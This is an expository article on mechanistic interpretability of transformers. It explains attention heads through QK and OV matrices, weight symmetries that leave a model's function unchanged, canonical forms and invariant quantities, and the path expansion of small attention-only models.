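# Equivalent linear-algebra decompositions of transformer computation and how interpretability researchers choose among them

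## How a transformer is written as matrices, and the ways of rewriting it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a piece of text and computes a score for every possible next fragment, mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices whose entries, the weights, are learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work back from those weights to the procedure the network carries out, a bit like recovering source code from a compiled program. Regrouping a product of matrices, multiplying it out, or splitting it into a sum leaves the result unchanged, but each version divides the computation into different parts. Researchers disagree about which version to interpret, and some doubt that there is one right choice.

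### The architecture, with GPT-2 small as the example

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but its parts also appear in much larger models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words), a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, vectors of width 768, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model has about 124.4 million weights. Thomas's *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* counts 38.6 million of them in the token embeddings, 28.3 million in attention and 56.7 million in the MLP layers.

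The embedding matrix W_E has 768 rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the column for each token in the text and adds a second learned vector that depends on the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding an output vector, which every later layer reads as part of the stream. Each of the 12 layers consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer.

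Attention layers are the only place where information passes from one position to another. Each contains 12 attention heads, and a head has four matrices: W_Q, W_K and W_V, which are 64 × 768, and W_O, which is 768 × 64. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head computes a query, a key and a value at each position,

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i,

each of them a vector of only 64 numbers. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and divides by √64:

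s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / 8.

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights A_ij by exponentiating each one and dividing by their total, so that the weights for a given i are positive and sum to one. Positions after i get weight zero. Finally the head averages the values with those weights and maps the average back up to width 768:

output at i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij v_j).

Serret (2026) explains the division by 8 in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*: if the entries of two 64-number vectors are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance 64, and dividing it by √64 brings the variance back to one. The formulas from here on omit this constant, since it can go into W_Q. They also omit biases, the constants that GPT-2 adds after its matrix multiplications.

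The attention layer's output is the sum of its 12 heads' outputs. Most code computes it by stacking the 12 averaged value vectors into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplying by one 768 × 768 matrix, since hardware does a single large multiplication efficiently. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observed that cutting this matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one per head, gives exactly the sum over heads. Writing the output as a sum shows that the heads work independently of each other.

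An MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a 3,072 × 768 matrix W_in, applies a fixed function called GELU to each of the 3,072 resulting numbers, and multiplies by a 768 × 3,072 matrix W_out to get back to the stream's width. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is a neuron. GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

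GPT-2 normalises the stream before every read. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Only the division is awkward for matrix algebra. An analyst can fold the other steps into the neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues do, which leaves one input-dependent scaling factor per position. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction and the shift. After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U, 50,257 × 768, turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 reuses its embedding weights for this step, so W_U is the transpose of W_E.

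The whole model can't be treated as one matrix because three of its operations are nonlinear: the softmax in the attention heads, GELU in the MLP layers, and the division in the normalisation. Everything else is linear or adds a constant, and an analyst can multiply two successive weight matrices together when no nonlinear operation comes between them.

### Rank, and matrices as sums

A vector in the residual stream is written as a list of 768 coordinates, which depend on a choice of axes, called a basis. The same vector has different coordinates in a different basis. For neuron activations, one basis stands out because GELU acts on each neuron's number separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would change the output. No such operation singles out a basis for queries, keys and values.

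The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. A rank-one matrix has the form u v^T, a column vector times a row vector. Applied to an input x, it gives u (v · x), which is the direction u scaled by how much of the direction v the input contains. Rank-one matrices are attractive as units of explanation because each one maps a single input direction to a single output direction. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices.

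Now take W_O W_V, the product that fixes what a head writes about a position it attends to. It is the head's OV matrix, W_OV for short. It is 768 × 768 and so has 589,824 entries, but everything that passes through it must pass through a vector of 64 numbers, so its rank is at most 64. If o_k is the k-th column of W_O and w_k^T is the k-th row of W_V, then

W_OV = o_1 w_1^T + o_2 w_2^T + … + o_64 w_64^T.

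Such sums are not unique. For example, with e_1 = (1, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1), the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals e_1 e_1^T + e_2 e_2^T. With f = (1, 1)/√2 and g = (1, −1)/√2, it also equals f f^T + g g^T, and nothing in the matrix favours either pair. Similarly, inserting any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R and its inverse between the head's factors turns them into W_O R and R^-1 W_V, which gives 64 new rank-one terms with the same sum. Singular value decomposition selects one sum by requiring the directions to be orthogonal, and researchers have to justify that extra condition.

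### One head, two accounts

Attention is usually explained as a lookup. Serret compares it to a database, which stores pairs of keys and values and returns the value whose key equals the query. Attention instead returns an average of the values, weighted by how similar each key is to the query. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the common reading of the query as "what information am I looking for?" and the key as "what information do I have to offer?". His example is the text "The Eiffel Tower is in". A head might produce a query at "in" for the last token of a proper noun, and a key at "Tower" marking it as such a token. The query and key align, so the score is high and the head copies the tower's location from "Tower" to "in".

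But the query and the key never appear in the score separately. Substitute their definitions and they vanish:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j.

The remaining score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of two residual vectors. On this account, the QK matrix gives a score to each pair of directions in the residual stream. If the stream at "in" contains a direction u, the stream at "Tower" contains a direction v, and u^T W_QK v is large, then "in" attends to "Tower", even if u and v are not similar.

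Both accounts give the same numbers on every input, but researchers using them study different objects. Someone who takes the lookup literally may ask what the seventeenth coordinate of the query represents. On the bilinear account that question has no answer, because the queries can change without changing any score. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the head has one, with W_Q = [1 0] and W_K = [0 2]. The score is then twice the first coordinate of x_i times the second coordinate of x_j. Changing the weights to W_Q = [10 0] and W_K = [0 0.2] makes every query ten times as large but leaves every score the same. Nanda concludes that queries and keys are intermediate states and unlikely to be directly interpretable. McCormick (2025) adds that the merged matrix has a practical advantage, because its output is in the same space as the token embeddings and researchers can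 compare it directly with the vectors of words.

The value side can be rewritten in a similar way. Since W_O is linear, it can move inside the average, and the head's output becomes Σ_j A_ij (W_OV x_j). Elhage and colleagues concluded from this that the choice of positions a head moves information from is separable from what it moves, which may be the most useful single fact about heads. The attention weights determine the source positions, and W_OV determines what is moved from them. Given those weights, the vector at the destination has no further influence on what arrives there.

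There is still a case for keeping the intermediate vectors. In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) makes the general argument that composing two maps removes the space between them from the description. This doesn't matter when explaining the attention score, which depends only on the composite, but it does when explaining, for example, the gradients that trained W_Q and W_K, which depend on how the product was factored. The 64-number bottleneck, an obvious feature of the head's construction, also appears in the combined 768 × 768 matrix only as a limit on its rank.

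### Readable forms and efficient forms

Almost every presentation of attention starts from queries, keys and values, and Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because descriptions of models tend to mirror efficient code. They thought the most efficient form of a computation was likely to differ from the equivalent form that people find easiest to understand. They also warn that code built on the merged OV and QK matrices would waste a great deal of computation. For a head of GPT-2 small, applying W_OV to one vector takes 589,824 multiplications, while applying W_V and then W_O takes 98,304. The gap is wider in McCormick's worked example, at 16 million against 1 million.

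The remark is a sound rule of thumb, but later engineering has produced an exception. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers for each token it has processed, instead of storing keys and values. Each of its 128 heads could rebuild its own keys and values from that vector through further matrices, but doing so for the whole text at every step would be wasteful. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, compared different orders of multiplication with identical weights and found that merging the query-side and key-side matrices first generally works best, particularly for long texts and small batches. The saving comes mainly from never forming the keys. The merged matrix has more entries than its two factors combined (786,432 per head against 262,144), so storing it takes more memory,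 and the best variant depends on the hardware. Engineers call this technique weight absorption, and *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) still describes it as the way such models run. In these models, the hardware roughly follows the form without keys that interpretability researchers prefer.

Position encoding limits when W_Q and W_K can be merged into a single matrix. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the stream at the start, so W_QK acts on vectors that already contain them and the merging is exact. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, after the multiplication by W_Q or W_K and before the dot product. *BellowsKV* (2026) explains that the value side can still be merged freely, but the rotation prevents this on the key side. The score can still be written as bilinear, but its matrix is then W_Q^T R W_K, where R depends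 on the distance between the two positions. The single preference table therefore becomes a set of tables, one for each distance. DeepSeek's design avoids this problem by carrying position in a separate small key of 64 numbers.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

People use "equivalent" and "decomposition" loosely for several operations that license quite different conclusions.

| Operation | Example | Is it exact? |
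|---|---|---|
| Different weights that compute the same function | Double W_Q and halve W_K | Yes, on every input |
| The same weights in a different order | Compute (W_O W_V) x in place of W_O (W_V x) | Yes, up to rounding |
| One fixed matrix as different sums of parts | Write W_OV as 64 rank-one terms, then as 64 others with the same total | Yes |
| An approximate replacement | Train a wider layer to imitate an attention layer's outputs | No |

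Some changes to the weights produce a different model that behaves identically. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) lists further examples, such as reordering the heads within a layer. The two models may still behave differently after more training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling W_Q up and W_K down by the same factor scales their gradients in opposite directions, so any ranking of heads by gradient size may change even though the function has not.

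Reordering does not change the weights. It relies only on the associativity of matrix multiplication, which is how *STAR-KV* (2026) describes weight absorption, or on distributing products over sums, which is how path expansion turns a whole model into a sum over paths. The equality holds for the given weights but not for the set of models one could train. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that training the merged matrix W_O W_V directly, and letting it take any value, removes the rank limit and so searches a different family of models.

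Splitting a matrix into a sum uses the same algebra as some changes of weights, which is probably the source of most of the confusion. Inserting R and R^-1 between W_O and W_V can mean building a second model with new weights, which shows that the coordinates of a value vector have no meaning by themselves. It can also mean keeping the model unchanged and writing its OV matrix as a different sum of 64 terms. The model's function alone doesn't determine which sum the analyst should use.

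An approximate replacement gives up exactness in the hope of getting simpler parts. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an "Attention Replacement Layer". The researchers trained a layer with many more heads to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs, penalising squared error and pushing the new layer's QK and OV matrices towards low rank. Some replacements can be mistaken for exact rewritings. A singular value decomposition with all 64 terms reproduces W_OV exactly, but keeping only the ten largest terms gives a different matrix. How much the discarded terms matter has to be tested, and a small average error is not enough evidence, because the error may be concentrated on the inputs of interest. Even a replacement that closely matches the original's outputs may compute them differently, so findings about its parts may not apply to the original.

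## Which changes to the weights leave the model unchanged

Two sets of weights can differ in every entry and still give the same output on every input. A finding that holds for one set but not the other can't be about the function they share. So before choosing a way to divide a computation, it helps to know which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged. Researchers call these changes reparameterisation symmetries. Only a few are known, and most take a line of algebra to verify.

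### Inside one attention head

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A. Replace W_Q by A W_Q, and W_K by A^-T W_K, where A^-T is the inverse of A's transpose. The new QK matrix is

(A W_Q)^T (A^-T W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K,

so every attention score stays the same. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K is the special case where A is twice the identity. A general A also mixes the coordinates of the queries and keys with each other, which does more damage to anyone trying to read them.

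A head with a two-dimensional stream and two-dimensional queries is enough to see this. Let W_Q be the identity and let W_K = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second. The QK matrix is then diag(2, 1). Now choose

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],  A^-T = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]],

with each inner bracket a row. The new W_Q is A, the new W_K is [[2, 0], [−2, 1]], and their product is still diag(2, 1). But the key of the input (1, 0) has changed from (2, 0) to (2, −2). The key of (0, 1) is (0, 1) in both versions, so two keys that stood at right angles now stand at 135 degrees. An analyst who groups keys by the angle between them would get different groups from two heads that always attend in the same way.

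On the value side, replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B^-1 also leaves the model unchanged for any invertible matrix B. B can be chosen independently of A.

In each attention head of GPT-2 small, W_Q and W_K have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together. A has 4,096 entries, which leaves 94,208 degrees of freedom that can affect the scores. This subtraction is right only if different choices of A always give different weights. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that they do when the QK matrix has the full rank of 64, since exactly one A then connects any two ways of factoring it. About 4 per cent of the parameters are therefore redundant, but changing A can still change every coordinate of every query.

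Some papers include only a subset of these changes. For example, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* allows only rotations and reflections on the query-key side, because it applies the same matrix to W_Q and W_K. We can apply any invertible matrix A to W_Q if we apply a second matrix to W_K that cancels its effect.

GPT-2 also adds a bias vector to each query and key. One might expect this to restrict A, but the biases can simply change along with the weights, b_Q to A b_Q and b_K to A^-T b_K. Multiplying out (W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K) gives four terms, and two of them don't depend on the source position j. The softmax ignores anything added equally to all the scores it compares, a symmetry that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list in its own right. What remains is

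x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j.

GPT-2's biases add further ways to change the weights without changing the model. The key bias has no effect on the attention weights, so all 64 of its entries can take any value. The query bias matters only through the vector W_K^T b_Q, which adds a term to each source position's score that does not depend on the destination's content. Because the attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the constant W_O b_V to the head's output, and an analyst can move that constant into the layer's output bias.

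### The residual stream, the heads and the neurons

Let O be an orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix (a rotation or reflection). Suppose we multiply everything that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, position vectors, W_O, W_out and output biases) by O on the left, and every matrix that reads from the stream by O^T on the right. Each stream vector x becomes Ox, and each read computes W O^T O x = W x, so the rest of the model receives the same inputs as before.

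Normalisation is the only obstacle to rotating the residual stream. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which rotation preserves, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same result. The learned scale on each coordinate does not commute with a rotation, but folding it into the next weight matrix removes the problem. In GPT-2, after this folding, the unembedding is no longer the exact transpose of the embedding. Stretching the stream unevenly would change the vector's length by different amounts for different inputs, so the division would change the model's output.

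LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, therefore allows only rotations that leave this vector fixed. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allow all rotations by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm preceded by a centring matrix, then absorbing that matrix into the weights before it. The two results are compatible because only the second changes the architecture. Interpretability researchers usually fold the normalisation in anyway, so the full set of rotations usually applies to the models they study.

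Every layer must use the same O. Each layer adds its output to the stream it reads from, so its input and output must share coordinates. Van Nierop shows that each layer can have its own rotation if one inserts extra matrices into these skip connections, though the extra matrices add as many parameters as they free.

Heads and neurons allow much less freedom. An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter, and the 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways. Neurons can also be reordered, provided that the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out are reordered in the same way. Reordering doesn't interfere with interpretation because it relabels parts without mixing them, which is one reason to treat heads and neurons as units.

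With some activation functions, one can also rescale a neuron's weights without changing the model's output. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones, satisfies ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every positive c, so one can multiply a neuron's row of W_in by c and divide its column of W_out by c. GELU lacks this property, and Theus and colleagues list only permutation symmetry for it. Many recent models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, a "gate" value that passes through a nonlinear function and an "up" value that does not. One can multiply the up weights by any nonzero c and divide the output weights by c, leaving the gate weights unchanged. A neuron's activation in a SwiGLU model therefore has no fixed size, but the direction it writes is fixed up to sign.

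Averaging the weights of two separately trained models usually gives a bad model. Theus and colleagues first used these symmetries to align the second model to the first, with one rotation of the stream, a reordering of the neurons in each layer and a matching of the heads. When they then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, the loss rose little or not at all for Vision Transformers (image models) and GPT-2 models. This suggests that much of the distance between the raw weights came from the choice of coordinates, though it doesn't show that the two models compute the same function.

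### What newer architectures rule out

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Because the group has only one W_K, changing it by A^-T requires changing every query matrix in the group by the same A. If GPT-2 small had three groups of four heads per layer, the query-key freedom in a layer would fall from 49,152 dimensions to 12,288. Sharing keys also makes some comparisons between heads in a group meaningful. If two of them compute the same query for some input, they still do after any permitted change.

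Rotary position encoding cuts much deeper. It sorts the 64 coordinates of each query and key into 32 planes and rotates each plane at its own speed as the position advances. The matrix R that it places between W_Q^T and W_K contains these 32 rotations; call it R_t for two positions separated by an offset t. After the change of weights the score becomes

x_i^T W_Q^T A^T R_t A^-T W_K x_j,

and A^T and A^-T can no longer meet and cancel, because R_t stands between them. They cancel only if A^T commutes with R_t at every offset. Since the 32 speeds are all different, A must then treat each plane separately, and within a plane it can only rotate and rescale. That takes two numbers per plane, 64 in all, in place of 4,096.

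The shear A from the earlier example fails this test. Before the change, at an offset where the plane is rotated by 90 degrees, the key (2, 0) for the input (1, 0) rotates to (0, 2), and its dot product with the query (1, 0) is 0. After the change, the key is (2, −2), which rotates to (2, 2), and the score is 2.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) derives the reduced freedom of rotary attention and shows that the value side keeps its full freedom. Adding position vectors to the stream at the start, as in the original sinusoidal scheme, does not reduce the freedom, since it only shifts the input to attention. The paper also suggests that the smaller symmetry makes rotary attention more expressive and that this helps explain its popularity. That explanation seems weak, since a head of GPT-2's size would gain only 4,032 effective parameters on top of 94,208.

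A rotary head's keys have some structure that can be interpreted on its own. A single coordinate of a key still means nothing by itself, but the plane that contains it is meaningful, because no permitted change to the weights mixes that plane with another. Rotation also makes the key bias matter, because the rotated bias differs between source positions.

The table gives the number of independent directions in which the weights can vary continuously without changing the model's output. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical model with GPT-2 small's dimensions and newer components.

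| Source of freedom | GPT-2 small | With rotary encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, per head | 4,096 | 64 |
| Values and outputs, per head | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| All 144 heads together | 1,179,648 | 599,040 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 293,761 | 294,528 |
| Scaling of neurons | 0 | 36,864 |

The symmetries of GPT-2 small's attention heads and residual stream have 1,473,409 dimensions in total, as van Nierop reports. That is a little over 1 per cent of the number of weights in the model. He adds that this may not be the full symmetry group. His count is incomplete because it leaves out the 9,216 entries of the key biases, which can also be changed without affecting the model's output.

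### Whether the list is complete

It is easy to check that a change to the weights preserves the model's function, but much harder to prove that a list of such changes is complete. The proofs so far cover only parts of a transformer.

The strongest result for ordinary attention is in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024), which considers a single multi-head softmax attention layer without biases, a mask or position encoding. Its first theorem states that heads with different QK matrices cannot cancel each other, so a sum of such heads is zero on every sequence only if every OV matrix in it is zero. If two layers give the same output on every sequence of every length, subtracting one from the other gives a sum over the heads of both that is always zero. Each head of the first layer must therefore have a partner in the second with the same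 QK and OV matrices. Once these products agree, their factors can differ only by an A and a B. The only weight changes that preserve the layer's output are therefore reordering the heads and choosing a different A and B for each head.

The theorem needs three conditions. The heads must be no wider than the stream, the QK and OV matrices must have the highest rank that their factors allow, and no two heads in a layer may share a QK matrix. The last condition is needed because two heads with the same QK matrix have the same attention pattern, so any part of one head's OV matrix can move to the other without changing the sum of their outputs. Randomly chosen weights meet all three conditions with probability one, and trained weights presumably do too. But a trained layer may come close to violating them, with two heads that attend almost alike or an OV matrix with many tiny singular values.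 Some further changes to the weights would then barely affect the model's output, and the theorem doesn't cover those changes.

Henry and colleagues analyze deeper networks by simplifying the layer. Their "lightning" attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as attention weights, which makes the whole network a polynomial in its inputs. Their proof uses the fact that polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients. For almost all weights, they find exactly three kinds of freedom: a constant factor that moves between layers, an invertible A for the queries and keys of each layer, and an invertible matrix applied to one layer's output and undone in the next. For a single layer with softmax, they prove that the QK matrix and value matrix are unique. For deeper softmax networks, they offer a conjecture and tested it numerically on two-layer networks with widths from 3 to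 10. The measured dimension matched the prediction each time. Their networks have one head per layer and no skip connections, whereas GPT-2 has multiple heads per layer and skip connections.

For rotary attention, Tran and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that the smaller set of changes again includes every change that leaves the model unchanged, except at a negligible set of weights.

Zhao and colleagues review results showing that MLP layers with ReLU activations can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. In the simplest case, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one value of b into the other. In experiments they cite, hidden symmetries became rarer as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper. For a whole transformer block, Tran, Vo and colleagues give only a sufficient condition for two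 sets of weights to compute the same function. The known symmetries therefore give at least some of the weight changes that leave a real model unchanged, and there may be more.

More changes to the weights are also possible if the model's output only has to stay the same on realistic text. All the theorems above require agreement on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues define weaker symmetries that preserve the output on a given set of data, or only on average over a distribution. If no real text puts a certain direction into the residual stream, the weights that read that direction can take any value without changing the output on such text. An interpretability researcher who tests an explanation on a sample of text checks only this weaker kind of agreement.

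### Importance scores that depend on the choice of weights

Engineers often rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how fast the loss would change if the weights moved slightly, and remove the lowest-ranked ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests whether such rankings stay the same when the weights change in a way that doesn't affect the model's outputs.

In theory they need not survive at all. Scaling W_Q up and W_K down by a factor c moves their gradients in opposite directions, so a head with original gradient sizes g_Q and g_K gets the squared score

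g_Q² / c² + g_K² c²,

which grows without limit as c increases. To produce any ranking one likes, leave the intended last head alone, raise the next one above it, and carry on upwards. The paper proves this for any number of heads, as long as none of the gradients is zero.

The experiments rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that the predictions were unchanged, and compared the head rankings before and after. They made 66 such comparisons on single layers of classifiers for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In the median comparison, one of the original top three heads remained in the top three. The most extreme result came from ranking all the heads of an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences and removing the lowest 15 per cent. The original and rescaled weights each led to the removal of 22 heads, 18 of which were the same. Accuracy after removal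 was 50.92 per cent, about chance, with the ranking from the original weights and 94.84 per cent with the ranking from the rescaled ones.

That was the largest gap in 14 comparisons, so it may not be typical. Over 324 runs on another model, the mean overlap among the top three heads was 0.787 after mild rescaling and 0.512 after aggressive rescaling. Mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on one task and less than one point on the sentiment task. The eight public models in the study were already close to balanced, and equalising their paired matrices took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. A raw ranking from an unmodified model may therefore be less arbitrary than the worst cases suggest. But some standard compression tools routinely rescale weights, and someone who computes gradients afterwards may not know this.

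Removing each head in turn and measuring the effect on the output gave the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons. This agreement is guaranteed because the test doesn't depend on how the weights are factored. Gradients with respect to the model's input don't depend on the factorization either, but scores computed from the weights' own coordinates can change with it.

### Standard forms and invariant quantities

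One remedy is to agree on a rule for choosing a single representative from each family of equivalent weights. The rule that needs the least computation rescales W_Q and W_K until they have the same overall size. With this rule, the same heads were selected for removal in both versions in all 14 whole-model comparisons, though *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that removing them could still harm accuracy. The rule fixes only the scale, so it still allows any rotation of the query coordinates.

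A stricter rule uses the singular value decomposition W_QK = U S V^T, where S has the singular values on its diagonal. The rule splits S equally between the two factors, so that W_Q = √S U^T and W_K = √S V^T. The documentation for *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, part of the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, describes a function, make_even, that splits any factored matrix this way. The library's loading option refactor_factored_attn_matrices applies the same idea to a model's attention heads. In the two-dimensional example, the rule makes both W_Q and W_K equal to diag(√2, 1), so the input (1, 0) gets the key (√2, 0). This is the third different key for that input, although the QK matrix has not changed.

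Even under this rule, the sign of each matched pair of directions is arbitrary, and equal singular values leave a rotation undetermined. Nearly equal singular values cause a related problem. The rule cannot be used in this form for rotary models, because it would mix the rotary planes. A standard form is also a convention. It gives two analysts who start from equivalent weights the same coordinates, but a rule that put all of S into W_K would do that just as well, so their agreement is not evidence that the coordinates are meaningful.

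The other remedy is to use only quantities that the symmetries cannot change. For a head without biases or rotary encoding, these are W_QK and W_OV, along with everything computed from them, such as attention weights and head outputs. Theus and colleagues treat the two products as the canonical description of a head, and match heads across models by the squared difference between their products. *Same Function, Different Gradients* constructs an invariant gradient score, which measures the gradient with respect to the product itself, restricted to changes that keep the product's rank. It proves that the choice of A does not affect this score. The method gives a single score for the pair of matrices, without scoring the individual coordinates inside.

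Query biases and rotary encoding require additional invariants. A query bias adds the vector W_K^T b_Q. With rotary encoding, the matrix that determines a head's scores at each offset t is a weighted sum of the same fixed matrices. Each rotary plane contributes two matrices of rank at most two, one multiplied by the cosine of the plane's angle at offset t and the other by the sine. A head with 32 planes therefore has 64 fixed matrices, which determine its scores at every offset.

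W_QK and W_OV still depend on the basis of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream turns W_QK into O W_QK O^T, which has the same singular values but can differ in every entry, so Theus and colleagues had to estimate a shared rotation before they could compare heads between models. Multiplying by the embedding matrix on both sides, W_E^T W_QK W_E, removes this remaining dependence, because the rotation of the embeddings cancels the rotation of the head. The rows and columns of the result correspond to tokens, which stay the same under any change of coordinates.

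## The case for multiplied-out products and paths

Elhage and colleagues designed their method to produce tables with a row and a column for every token, because a person can look words up in them. They treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results, since the coordinates of these vectors are arbitrary, and multiply the matrices together until each row and column of the product corresponds to a token.

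*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) developed the multiplied-out form on toy models with at most two attention layers, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the equations. The more drastic simplification was to omit MLP layers, which leaves the softmax as the only nonlinear operation.

### Multiplying out the layers

Write X for the matrix whose columns are the residual stream vectors x_1, …, x_n, one per position. W_V and W_O act on each column separately, while the attention weights mix the columns. The tensor product A ⊗ W stands for doing both, so that column i of (A ⊗ W) X is Σ_j A_ij W x_j. Two such operations in succession combine by the rule (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV. With I for the identity, the three steps of a head become

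h(X) = (I ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ I)(I ⊗ W_V) X = (A ⊗ W_OV) X.

This is the separation described earlier between where a head reads and what it moves, written so that an analyst can multiply it by other layers' matrices.

A model with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its scores for the next token (the logits) come from the matrix W_U W_E. It doesn't use any earlier tokens, so the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

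Now add one attention layer. If t is the text, with each token written as a column containing a single 1, the logits are

(I ⊗ W_U)(I ⊗ I + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h)(I ⊗ W_E) t.

The middle bracket contains an identity because the layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it. Multiplying out gives

(I ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t.

Path expansion rewrites a product of layers as a sum of paths. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Each of the other terms is a path through one head h, and its matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E gives the effect of attending to any token on the output score of any other. The head's attention scores come from a second token-by-token matrix, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E.

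A second layer contributes another bracket of the same kind. The expansion then has the direct path, a term for each head in either layer, and a new kind of term for each pair of heads in successive layers:

A^h2 A^h1 ⊗ W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E.

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the pair can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

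With H heads per layer and L layers, there are (1 + H)^L paths, because each path either skips a layer or passes through one of its heads. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths: 1 direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers, which give 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths, far too many for anyone to read. But about three quarters of those paths run through 11 or 12 heads, and only 9,648 run through one or two. The method can still be practical for deep models if long paths contribute little, which researchers have to measure.

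### Virtual weights and composition

The same multiplication works between any two layers. One layer writes to the residual stream with its output matrix W_out, and a later layer reads from it with its input matrix W_in, so the product W_in W_out gives the direct effect of the first on the second. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. Rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged. For two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the product is 3,072 × 3,072, with one entry for each pair of neurons.

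The main reason to study virtual weights rather than the residual stream itself is that so many parts of the model share the stream that it is hard to interpret directly. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and about the same number of later neurons will read from it. Virtual weights isolate the connection between a component that writes to the stream and a later one that reads from it.

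The expansion is a sum of fixed tables only once the attention weights A are known, and these depend on the text. To justify treating the attention weights separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. The second run gives the same logits, but they are now a linear function of the tokens.

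Freezing the attention patterns leaves them unexplained, and in a two-layer model they need a separate expansion. A second-layer head reads the sum of 13 parts, the embedding and the outputs of 12 first-layer heads. The head's attention score, x_i^T W_QK x_j, contains this sum twice, so multiplying it out gives 169 terms.

An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways. In Q-composition it changes the later head's queries, in K-composition its keys, and in V-composition its values. The first two change where the later head attends, and only V-composition produces a virtual attention head. To measure K-composition, Elhage and colleagues take

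‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK, and V-composition uses W_OV^h2 in its place.

### What the small models contained

Elhage and colleagues combine the two token tables of a one-layer model into skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. The QK table determines which earlier token the current one attends to, and the OV table determines which next tokens become more likely. Searching for large entries, they found "Israel … K" followed by "nes", the beginning of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Other entries depend on how the vocabulary splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph", and some heads at "R" attend back to " Ralph"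 and predict "alph".
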